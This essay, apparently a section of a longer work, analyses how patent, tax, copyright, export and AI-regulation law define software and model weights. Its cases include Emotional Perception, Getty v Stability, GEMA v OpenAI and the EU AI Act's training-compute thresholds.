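| The current reading decides which segment appears | removed | kept |
| A delay comes before any change of segment | removed | kept |
| The picture pans from one segment to the next | removed | removed |

The examiner regarded most of the gauge as a presentation of information. The hearing officer thought that choosing a segment from live sensor data linked the display to the real world, and that preventing flicker made it less distracting for the person steering. An EPO board had already found a technical effect in a system that held back advertisements near road junctions to avoid distracting drivers. The hearing officer considered the panning and some details about the centre of the dial merely attractive.

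Whatever passes the filter must still be new and inventive. British examiners judge inventiveness with the test from a 2007 case, *Pozzoli*. They identify the skilled person and what that person commonly knows, state the inventive concept, list how it differs from earlier work, and ask whether those differences would have been obvious. FLIR's examiner had not done this properly, so the hearing officer sent the application back. The closest earlier work was probably a wind gauge in an American application by Garmin, and the main difference might be the delay before FLIR's display changes. FLIR's patent may therefore depend on whether that delay would have been obvious to an engineer.

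### A network that recommends music

Before 2026, British courts followed a test that the Court of Appeal had set out in *Aerotel v Telco* in October 2006:

1. Work out what the claim covers.
2. Identify what the inventor has actually contributed.
3. Ask whether that contribution falls solely within the excluded matter.
4. If it does not, check that the contribution is technical.

An examiner cannot identify an invention's contribution without comparing it with earlier work, so *Aerotel* made novelty part of deciding whether there was an invention. *Flook* had done something similar in the United States. A month after *Aerotel*, an EPO board in *Duns* rejected this reasoning as "not consistent with a good-faith interpretation" of the treaty, but British courts continued to follow *Aerotel* for almost twenty years.

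The case that ended it began in April 2019, when a company called Emotional Perception AI applied for a patent on a way of recommending music and other media. Existing recommenders can rely on labels that people attach to songs. The company wanted to use only measurable properties of the recording to recommend songs that would feel similar to the listener. Faegre Drinker's *UK Supreme Court Sets New Standard for AI Patentability* (2026) gives tempo, tone and rhythm as examples of these properties.

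The invention uses an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them together with another number called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the result:

*y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)*

Here the *x*s are the inputs, the *w*s are their weights, *b* is the bias, *f* is the activation function and *y* is the unit's output. During training, the company's system measures the distance between two files in two ways. One distance reflects how differently people would describe the files, and the other comes from the network's processing of their physical properties. Suppose two mournful songs are 0.2 apart by the first measure and 0.9 apart by the second. The training procedure treats the difference of 0.7 as an error and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce it. After training on enough pairs, the network can place a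 song that nobody has described near others that evoke a similar feeling, and the system can send one of those to the listener.

The UKIPO's hearing officer refused the application in June 2022 because it related to a computer program as such. The High Court reversed that decision in November 2023, holding that the network was not a computer program because it had learned its behaviour in training and no person had written it as code. The Court of Appeal restored the refusal in *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks -v- Emotional Perception AI* (2024). The judges defined a computer as "a machine which processes information" and a program as "a set of instructions for a computer to do something". On those definitions, the network was a computer and its weights and biases were a program. They also found no technical contribution, as the intellectual property blog IPKat (2026)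 recounts.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The company argued in the Supreme Court that a computer must have a central processor that carries out a sequence of logical instructions. An engineer can build a neural network directly as an electronic circuit, without such a processor or sequence. The company reasoned that a network run on an ordinary computer works in the same way, so it cannot be a program either.

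The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the company's definition in February 2026. According to the official summary of *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), that definition would tie the treaty to one currently popular technology and leave out analogue and quantum computers. The justices also found the Court of Appeal's definition too broad, since an oven, a smoke detector and an old jukebox all process information. In their view, a machine is a computer if it performs computations, whatever its hardware, and a program is a set of instructions that any kind of computer can follow to manipulate data in a desired way.

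A neural network fits that definition. The justices treated the whole network as the program, including its connections, activation functions, weights and biases. IPPT's *Artificial Neural Networks are “programs for computers”* (2026), a set of headnotes to the judgment, adds that this holds even if a manufacturer freezes the weights into a circuit, and that instructions created by a computer count as much as those written by a person. The court's "program" therefore covers roughly what AI researchers call a model.

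The company still won its appeal. The justices abandoned *Aerotel* and adopted the any-hardware approach. Under that approach, the claim described an invention because a neural network needs a machine to run on. The claim also mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device.

The justices gave two main reasons for the change. First, British courts should follow the EPO's Enlarged Board unless they are convinced that its view is wrong or outside the range of reasonable disagreement. G 1/19 had endorsed the any-hardware approach and, by implication, the criticism of *Aerotel*. Second, the justices thought that *Aerotel* misread Article 52, which separately requires that something be an invention, be new and be inventive. The UKIPO had argued that the two approaches lead to the same results, but the justices considered this unprovable and, as Mondaq reports, no good reason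 to reject G 1/19 in any case.

The filter in the FLIR decision comes from this judgment, where the justices call it the "intermediate step". They left out COMVIK's rule about putting non-technical aims into the problem, and kept *Pozzoli* as the test for inventiveness. They declined to define the intermediate step more fully or apply it to the music recommender, and sent that task back to the UKIPO, because nobody in Britain had used the step before and the lower courts had not considered it.

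### A second refusal

In a March 2026 report, the UKIPO's examiner applied the filter at two different points in the analysis. According to D Young & Co's *Navigating the post-Aerotel landscape*, the examiner first removed the non-technical features and compared the rest with earlier work. The examiner then started again, listed the claim's differences from earlier work, and removed the non-technical ones. The claim failed both times for lack of an inventive step.

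A further report in May reached the same conclusion. According to GJE, a firm of patent attorneys, the examiner reasoned that running a network on a computer has no technical effect beyond that of running any software. The examiner also reasoned that matching a recording's properties to the feelings people would have about it was not technical. Without those features, the claim covered a processor capable of hosting and training neural networks, a memory for files, a communications network and a device for playing the files. The examiner found all of these in an earlier application by Apple.

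The UKIPO also published a practice note for its examiners. CMS's *UK patent practice note about search and examination* reports that the note refers them to the EPO's guidelines without making those guidelines binding, and does not specify whether the filter should come before or after the comparison with earlier work. The hearing was on 4 August, and by 2 October the hearing officer had again refused Emotional Perception's patent. World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* quotes the company's counsel criticising the office's "archaic thinking".

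### Whether "technical" has a definite meaning

Critics can object that the test depends on the word "technical", which the treaty does not define. In G 1/19 the Enlarged Board declined to fix the word's limits, writing that "the notion of technicality needs to remain open". The Board also acknowledged that the first hurdle may have become easier to clear and the second harder. On this view, the any-hardware test has only postponed the question of what counts as technical.

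The August hearing supports this. Marks & Clerk, whose patent attorneys attended as observers, report that the UKIPO asked whether it would be technical for the company to train a similar network on court judgments and past loan applications to replace a bank's loan officer. A yes would suggest that the training method itself is technical, while a no would suggest that the answer depends on the data or the purpose.

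Both criteria are uncomfortable. Sound and images look more technical than business records, but translation software can count as technical even though it processes ordinary text. If purpose is the test, two identical networks could be treated differently because one serves medicine and the other finance, which Marks & Clerk think begins to look like a value judgment about the field. The company also argued that its training improved the internal working of the computer. The American patent office had accepted a similar argument in *Desjardins*, but the UK Supreme Court had called a neural network abstract, which makes it awkward to describe a better network as a better machine.

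Defenders can reply that the question is better asked at the later stage. By then an examiner has a list of features, past decisions about similar ones and, usually, a search of earlier work, so any disagreement is about something specific. FLIR's hearing officer could point to the features the examiner had wrongly removed and give a reason for each. The new approach may also push the UKIPO to search more often, which Tufty the Cat expects because examiners should now always need to identify the closest earlier work. In a recent case about a glucose display for diabetes patients, the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for many EU countries, compared the invention with earlier work before asking which of the differences were technical.

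This reply is partly right. Evidence of earlier work can settle whether FLIR's delay is new, and perhaps whether it was obvious, but not whether a new feature is technical. Emotional Perception lost on that last point. Changing the order of the steps made no difference because the examiner considered everything new in the claim non-technical. A reader who commented on Tufty the Cat's post thought the training method did interact with the technical features and did not appear in the earlier documents. If the examiner had agreed about the interaction, the rest of the case would have depended on evidence.

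It is also unclear how much the new test has changed. Tufty the Cat predicted in February that the music recommender would probably fail and that what is patentable in the UK would not change much. The refusal fits that prediction. Lewis Silkin see the FLIR decision as a sign that the new test can produce different results, but FLIR's examiner had objected under both tests, and nobody knows what the hearing officer would have decided under *Aerotel*.

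The test seems most reliable when software reads a sensor or controls equipment, and least reliable when it produces a judgment for a person to act on. The hiring vendor's claim would count as an invention because it mentions a computer. An examiner would then probably remove the scoring and ranking of applicants as business administration, leaving a computer that receives text and displays a list. If the vendor used the same network design to find fractures in X-rays, the examiner might keep much more of the claim.

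## The view that each law should define software for its own purpose

On this view, each statute should define software to suit its own purpose, even if two statutes then classify the same file differently. Patent examiners have to decide whether an invention is more than a program, but tax officials, copyright judges and export officers seldom need to know that about the files they handle. A tax official needs to know whether a customer bought goods, and an export officer needs to know whether a foreign army could use the file. Its supporters therefore consider the long search for a single line between an algorithm and its application unnecessary.

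Lawyers had this idea before software existed. In 1893 the US Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law, although botanists call them fruit. The legal scholar Walter Wheeler Cook, in *"Substance" and "Procedure" in the Conflict of Laws* (1933), criticised lawyers for assuming that a word has the same scope in every rule that contains it. He wrote that this habit had "all the tenacity of original sin".

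### Software as taxable goods

American software firms ran into the problem early. A speaker at a 2002 reunion of the industry's trade association, quoted in *Fabian Patents*, recalled that the federal government had treated software as intangible while the states had treated it as tangible. As a result, software did not qualify for certain federal tax benefits but was subject to state sales tax.

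The Sixth Circuit's *Comshare, Inc. v. United States of America* (1994) describes how a business that invested in tangible property could subtract a percentage of the cost from its federal tax bill and write off the cost faster. With a 10% credit, a firm that spent $500,000 on a program would save $50,000, but only if the program was tangible.

Programs then usually arrived on tapes or disks, so both sides could argue about whether they were tangible. Some judges used an "intrinsic value" test, which came from a 1977 case about recordings of seismic data. A judge of the United States Tax Court explained that the test compares the buyer's investment in the intangible content with the investment in the object carrying it. A $500,000 program on a $20 tape would look almost wholly intangible. In *Norwest Corp. v. Commissioner* (1997), decided more than ten years after Congress repealed the credit,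 the Tax Court majority criticised this test and held that a bank's purchased software was tangible property.

The bank had bought copies to use, with no right to reproduce them outside its own group of companies. In a later Californian case, Microsoft's customers had paid for the right to copy and install software. According to The Tax Adviser (2013), the state's appeal court said the issue was whether that right was tangible, not whether the software was, and held that the right was intangible. The two decisions are easy to reconcile, because a copy of a program and a right to make copies are different things to sell.

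A May 2026 Tennessee decision is a better test of this view. PwC reports that, under the decision, prewritten software is intangible for the state's business tax, even though the sales tax statutes define it as tangible. The software company SAP had challenged a tax bill for 2014 to 2018. Reed Smith's *Tennessee Court of Appeals confirms sales of software are not subject to business tax* explains that state officials had classified everything SAP sold as services. SAP replied that its software was intangible property and its cloud hosting was a lease of tangible equipment located outside Tennessee.

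A legislature can choose to tax a sale under one statute and exempt the same sale under another, so the Tennessee result is not contradictory. The older federal and state positions are weaker evidence for the view, because each government chose the label that brought in more money and probably had no considered idea of what software is for.

### Idea and expression in code

Copyright has a clearer purpose, to reward authors for what they express while leaving the ideas free for others. So the American statute denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation". A judge in a software case has to find the expression in a text written mainly to make a machine do something.

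*Apple v. Franklin* (1983) arose because Franklin copied Apple's operating system, including an Apple programmer's name, so that its computer could run programs written for the Apple II. Franklin argued that an operating system was an uncopyrightable method of operation, and that copyright did not cover object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. If other programmers could write a different program that did the same job, Apple's program was one expression of an idea and copyright protected it. The judges regarded Franklin's wish to run existing Apple software as a commercial aim with no bearing on the "somewhat metaphysical issue" of where idea and expression merge.

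Franklin had copied code, but in *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986) the same court dealt with a rival that had copied a program's organisation. Elaine Whelan had written a program for running a dental laboratory's business, and Rand Jaslow produced a version in another programming language for smaller computers. The judges treated the program's purpose, which was to run a dental laboratory efficiently, as its idea, and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. Programmers could organise such a program in many ways, so copyright protected how Whelan had organised hers.

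This gave the first author a great deal. It also assumed that a program contains only one idea, although most programs consist of many smaller routines with purposes of their own. The Second Circuit made that criticism in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai had used his old employer's code for about 30% of a component that let a scheduling program run on different operating systems. When Altai found out, it had other programmers rewrite the component without looking at the copied code. The court had to decide whether the rewritten version still copied too much of the structure, and it did so in three steps:

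1. *Abstraction*: describe the program at several levels, from its general purpose down to its individual lines.
2. *Filtration*: at each level, remove the ideas, whatever efficiency or outside requirements dictated, and whatever was already in the public domain.
3. *Comparison*: ask whether the rival copied a substantial part of what remains.

Suppose the hiring vendor accuses a competitor of copying its program's structure. The competitor has written all its own code, in a different language.

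| Level | The vendor's program | After filtration |
|---|---|---|
| purpose | ranks applicants for a job | removed, as an idea |
| order of operations | reads, scores, then sorts | removed, since nothing can sort scores it has not calculated |
| dates | in the format the employer's payroll system accepts | removed, as an outside requirement |
| sorting routine | a textbook method | removed, as public domain |
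| skills | 212 skills under nineteen headings that the vendor devised | kept |
| code | the vendor's own text | kept |

The competitor did not copy the text, but if it used the same nineteen headings, the judge would ask how much they matter to the program as a whole. Under *Whelan*, the vendor could have claimed much more of the structure, because there are other ways to organise a program that ranks applicants. Altai's rewritten component did not infringe, because little of what the two programs shared remained after filtering.

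In *SAS v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a program's functions, its programming language and the format of its data files are not protected expression in the program. It reasoned that protecting the functions would let a company monopolise ideas. SAS Institute sells statistical software, and its customers write scripts in the SAS language. World Programming had studied a licensed copy and the manuals, without seeing the source code, and written a product that ran the same scripts and gave the same results. SAS also lost on copyright in an American appeals court in 2023, though it had by then won damages in the United States for fraud and breach of its licence.

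The US Supreme Court has not decided whether "declaring code" is expression or a method of operation, though it could have done so in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). A Java programmer can write `Math.max(4, 6)` to get the larger of two numbers. Declaring code connects that name to the "implementing code" that makes the comparison. For its Android phone system, Google wrote its own implementing code but copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code so that Java programmers could keep using the commands they knew. The Court assumed, for argument's sake, that copyright covered those lines, and ruled for Google by six votes to two because the copying was fair use.

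These cases count against a simple version of the view. The American judges applied the same law for the same purpose but drew the line between idea and expression in quite different places. They knew from the law's purpose that they should look for expression, but not how much of a program's structure counts as expression. Even so, *Altai* gave them a more specific task than the abstract-idea test has given patent judges, because they can apply a filter with named categories to a program piece by piece.

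### Encryption code as a munition and as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s and wanted to publish it. American export law then classified strong encryption as a munition. When he asked the State Department in 1992, officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the government could not make him seek permission before publishing his work.

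Export officials cared about what the code could do. A foreign government that compiled Snuffle could hide its messages from American intelligence agencies, whatever Bernstein had meant to communicate. Judges applying the First Amendment's protection of free speech cared whether people use source code to exchange ideas. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and a Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999, two to one. The majority compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations and economists' use of graphs. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer.

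Both descriptions are accurate, so *Bernstein* is perhaps the best example for this view. The panel could accept that Snuffle was a controlled item and still find the licensing scheme unconstitutional, since officials had too much discretion and faced no firm deadline. It did not have to decide what Snuffle "really" was. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before they could decide.

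The export rules of that period also show that a definition written for one purpose can look odd to outsiders. Officials let people export a printed cryptography textbook without a licence but required one for a floppy disk containing the book's source code. They reasoned that the disk was ready to use and the book was not, although anyone could produce the disk by scanning or retyping the code.

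The reasoning in the panel's decision applies poorly to a model's weights. The panel limited its decision to source code, which cryptographers can read and discuss, and added that much software is not expressive. Nobody reads billions of weights to learn what their author thinks. A company could argue that publishing weights helps researchers exchange ideas, but that would be a different argument from Bernstein's.

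### Whether weights contain the works they learned from

Within a week in November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled on whether a model contains copies of its training material.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court of Justice considered Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Stability had trained it on huge numbers of images from the internet, including some from Getty's websites. Getty dropped its training claim because it had no evidence that any training took place in Britain. It dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

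Getty's remaining copyright claim was about the weights. Under British law, a person can infringe copyright by importing an "article" that they have reason to believe is an "infringing copy". An imported article is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making the weights in Britain would have been unlawful because training had involved copying its photographs onto servers. It did not say that the weights contained the photographs.

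Mrs Justice Joanna Smith first held that an intangible file can be an article. Stability had cited a case in which importing shoes meant physically receiving them, and others in which judges said that nobody can possess information. She found that the remark about receiving goods was tied to the facts of the shoe case, and that the other cases did not concern the copyright statute. That statute covers storage "in any medium by electronic means", and she thought that limiting articles to physical objects would leave authors unprotected when people trade in electronic copies. Her purpose-based interpretation favoured Getty on this point.

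Getty still lost, because the judge held that an infringing copy must at some time have contained a copy. A memory chip in a 2004 case had counted as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held Sony's data, but she found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's pictures. An expert had noted that one training dataset was about 220 terabytes, while the weights of an early version of the model were 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times smaller.

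Getty's appeal depends on whether an intangible article must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy, as Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge gave permission to appeal because the point was "both novel and important" and could affect ordinary software as well as AI. The hearing was in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

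The evidence was different in the Munich case, where GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judgment of the city's regional court, GEMA's lawyers turned off web search and asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" The chatbot still produced altered versions of the lyrics. Nobody disputed that the training data had included the songs.

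The judges inferred from those answers that the models had memorised the lyrics, and held that memorised lyrics are a copy. GEMA did not have to point to a separate record inside the model. According to CMS, the court thought it irrelevant that the songs existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, as long as the model could produce them recognisably. The judges also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, covers preparing training data but not the memorisation that happens in training. OpenAI appealed to Munich's higher regional court.

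*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on IPKat, objects that a model able to reproduce a work does not necessarily store it in any relevant sense. It cites an estimate that language models store only about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold 450 megabytes, far too little for everything it was trained on but ample for nine songs. Stability's 3.44 gigabytes are likewise far too little for all the training data but ample for some individual works. A low average capacity shows that a model cannot have kept most of its training data, but it is weak evidence about whether the model kept one famous lyric. The chatbot recited the lyrics in response to questions of a few words, with web search turned off, so most of what it recited must have come from the weights.

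The two judgments therefore conflict less than their results suggest. The experts in London agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of some training images, but Getty offered no evidence that it had done so with Getty's own works. With evidence like GEMA's, an English judge might also have found a copy. The judges still seem to differ over what storage means. Smith described weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" they had learned, while the Munich court counted a pattern that could yield the song as storage.

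The Munich court went further in July 2026, in a case about Suno, a music generator. LG München I (2026) prohibited Suno from storing six songs as parameters in a model in Germany and from copying them in the United States to train one. In the London case, the main claim did not proceed because the training took place abroad. The kind of model does not explain the difference, because Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model and Suno's product includes one too.

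GEMA's evidence against Suno looks weaker than its evidence against OpenAI. GEMA's staff entered a song's complete lyrics, title and style, up to 176 times for one song, and GEMA chose the outputs that showed the most striking infringement. But the prompts did not include the melodies. The ruling was not yet final on the day it was issued, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report published that day on the German music site laut.de.

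Judges can sometimes avoid the question of what a model's weights contain by ruling on what a product shows its users. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers. Such liability would give publishers a remedy even if no one could find their articles in the weights.

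### The export rule of January 2025

The US Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, set limits on exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, put the weights of some AI models on the list of controlled technology. It defined model weights as the numerical parameters within an AI model that help determine its outputs in response to inputs. Whether those weights contain songs does not matter for export control. The control on weights applied to models whose training had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

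A developer would have needed a licence to send such a file to most foreign recipients, though an exception covered many companies based in the United States and eighteen partner countries and territories. The rule did not cover any model whose weights the developer had published. It also did not cover unpublished models less powerful than the best published ones, because a rival government could download a better one.

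The law could therefore treat two files containing the same numbers differently. Anybody could send a company's weights anywhere if the company had put them on a public website, but sending them to one customer abroad could have been an offence if it had kept them on its own servers. This distinction makes sense as export policy, though not as a description of the file, because a licence requirement can only keep a file from people who cannot already get it. The rule also created an incentive to publish a dangerous model, which officials would presumably have had to deal with if the rule had lasted.

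Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying that it would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. It also told its officials not to enforce the rule, so the definition was never tested in practice.

### One file under several laws

Different definitions of software do suit laws with different purposes. A single definition could not have settled which receipts Tennessee should tax, whether Bernstein could publish, and whether OpenAI had copied a song, as a Munich court had to decide. The weights of a neural network already count as a program under British patent law, but it would be strange if that alone decided whether they infringe a photographer's copyright.

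Most of the resulting differences are only a nuisance. SAP, for example, can treat its software as tangible on one tax form and intangible on another. The difficulty is greater when an action that satisfies one law creates liability under another. Under the 2025 export rule, a developer could have escaped the control on its weights by publishing them. But Smith found that each download into Britain would count as an import if the weights were an infringing copy, while using the model through Stability's website would not, because the file stayed on servers abroad. Under the Munich court's reasoning, anyone who stored the published file in Germany might also be storing the songs the model had memorised. The developer could obey all of these laws by giving up open release and applying for export licences.

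Customers may be less able to manage this than developers. If the model that the hiring vendor downloaded has memorised a German pop song, the vendor might be making an unlawful copy by keeping the file on a server in Frankfurt, even if its product never displays the lyrics. The vendor can't practically check billions of parameters for songs, and the definition that exposes it to liability was designed with music royalties in mind.

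Legislators also have less freedom to invent definitions than the view assumes. In *Getty*, the statute defined "infringing copy" by how the article was made, and Getty argued that judges should apply that definition as written. Smith preferred the approach of an earlier judge, who had said in a pensions case that a defined expression is "seldom an arbitrary label". She held that the ordinary idea of a copy still limited the phrase. Judges may therefore read the familiar meaning of a word such as "copy", "software" or "model" back into a statute that gives it a special one. This risk was smaller for the export rule, because it described a set of numbers and the amount of computation used to produce them.

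## The case for regulating the model by its training compute

The EU's AI Act, like the American export rule of January 2025, sets a threshold for training compute, and the EU threshold is in force. Some specialists think training compute is the best measure now available for deciding which models regulators should examine.

The main argument for regulating by training compute is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and researchers call the measure of its errors "loss". In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs generally produced lower losses. If that relationship holds, a developer that cuts its compute to avoid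 a rule will also get a weaker model.

Developers also know a model's training compute early, because they have to plan and pay for a large training run in advance. Outsiders may be able to check what a developer reports, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data. Since large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold exempts small developers without anyone having to define a small company.

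In an earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider compute much more suitable than other proposed measures for identifying models that need scrutiny. Lennart Heim co-wrote both works, so they are not independent endorsements.

### Counting the operations

For many large language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

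*C ≈ 6ND*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training run. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about four more operations per parameter to work out how the parameters should change, for a total of about six. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 7.5 × 10²² operations.

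A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran in seconds, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. If each chip can do 989 trillion operations a second but achieves half that speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost about $11 million.

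The hiring vendor is nowhere near this scale. If it fine-tunes a model of 100 billion parameters on 5,000 job applications of 1,000 tokens each, the formula gives 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of that run. (The EU has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model.)

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, because a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false report. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. They are less confident about finding training runs that nobody has reported. It is unclear whether the AI Act lets officials demand records from cloud companies, and the researchers expect thorough checking to require new laws or international agreements. They found that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only maker of recent reasoning models that had published details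 of how it divided its compute.

Outsiders could in principle check the figures, but for now they mostly rely on what developers tell them. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

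### The American order and the European presumption

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share their safety test results. It set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order did not ban training or releasing models above either threshold. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, still use training compute to help decide which companies they cover.

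The lower of the EU's two training-compute thresholds helps developers work out whether they have a general-purpose AI model. The Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently, but gives no test for either. In July 2025 the Commission therefore adopted an indicative criterion. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

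The Commission set the threshold at 10²³ operations because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. But a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold may be. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. When the guidelines came out, The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the threshold and another 126 that might have.

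The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It then classifies the model as having systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training starts.

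The 2026 amendment changed neither figure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, so the threshold in Article 51 is unchanged. An independent website's guide to the amendment, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of them to the threshold. The lower figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, so Parliament did not need to change it.

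The Commission can change the higher figure by itself, through a delegated act. In 2025 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission was preparing an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note from February 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

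### Two trillion more tokens

Suppose two developers each train a model with 100 billion parameters and the same architecture, but one of them uses slightly more text.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| training tokens | 15 trillion | 17 trillion |
| training compute (6*ND*) | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.02 × 10²⁵ |
| presumption of systemic risk | no | yes |

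B's model has had about 13% more training than A's. It will probably predict text a little better, unless the extra two trillion tokens were of poor quality, but most users would struggle to tell the two models apart. No new ability appears at 10²⁵ operations. Yet B has to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk, while A has those duties only if its model actually has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it.

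The measurement is also less precise than the threshold. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A's honest estimate of 9.0 × 10²⁴ could therefore describe a run that took up to 1.17 × 10²⁵ operations, more than B used. How carefully each developer kept its records could determine which of them has the extra duties.

Any numerical threshold, such as a voting age, treats some nearly identical cases differently. This matters less if the cases the legislator wants to separate are far apart. The hiring vendor's fine-tuning and a run of 10²⁶ operations differ by a factor of more than thirty million, so a 30% error would not lead anyone to confuse them. Developer B can also argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is not among the most advanced. It would have a reasonable case, since the Commission considers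 how far a model exceeds the threshold and B's model is only slightly above it.

### How many models will cross the line

The amount of compute in the largest training runs grew four- or five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold catches more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will be above each line by the end of 2028. They used Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes a model if, for example, it cost more than $1 million to train or has over a million monthly users. They fitted trends to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and then worked in three stages:

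1. *Project the total compute for AI.* They assumed that it would grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed analysis of chip supply and spending, and 6.3, the growth rate of training compute in their own data.
2. *Set aside a share for training models that developers release.* They used 40% for 2025 and 2026 and 30% for 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research experiments and to running finished models.
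3. *Divide that share among models of different sizes.* In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90% of the training compute, and they assumed that this pattern would roughly continue.

For example, suppose developers use 10²⁷ operations in a year to train the models they release. If 90% of that goes to models averaging 6 × 10²⁵ operations each, they will release fifteen such models.

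| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning warn that their medians may be too low, because the list includes only notable models. On the other hand, some of the models they count will not be for sale in Europe. The result also depends on the largest model's share of the compute, since a model that uses half leaves enough for at most one other of the same size.

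The counts published in 2026 are too inconsistent to test the forecast. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a website relaying Epoch AI's data, reported 12 models above 10²⁵ in April, and its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30 in May. But Kumar and Manning had already found about 30 a year earlier, also using Epoch AI's data. A cumulative count shouldn't fall, so these counts were probably based on different criteria. If the true number in May was only a little over 30, the forecast is too high so far. However, Bertuzzi wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months.

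The number of models matters because somebody has to examine them. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With 165 models, each person would have four or five, although many of the older models would need little attention by then.

Erben and colleagues think the 10²⁵ threshold already covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommend raising it to 10²⁶, reviewing it twice a year, and using it to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that 10²⁶ would not pick out so few for long, since 81 models may be above it by the end of 2028.

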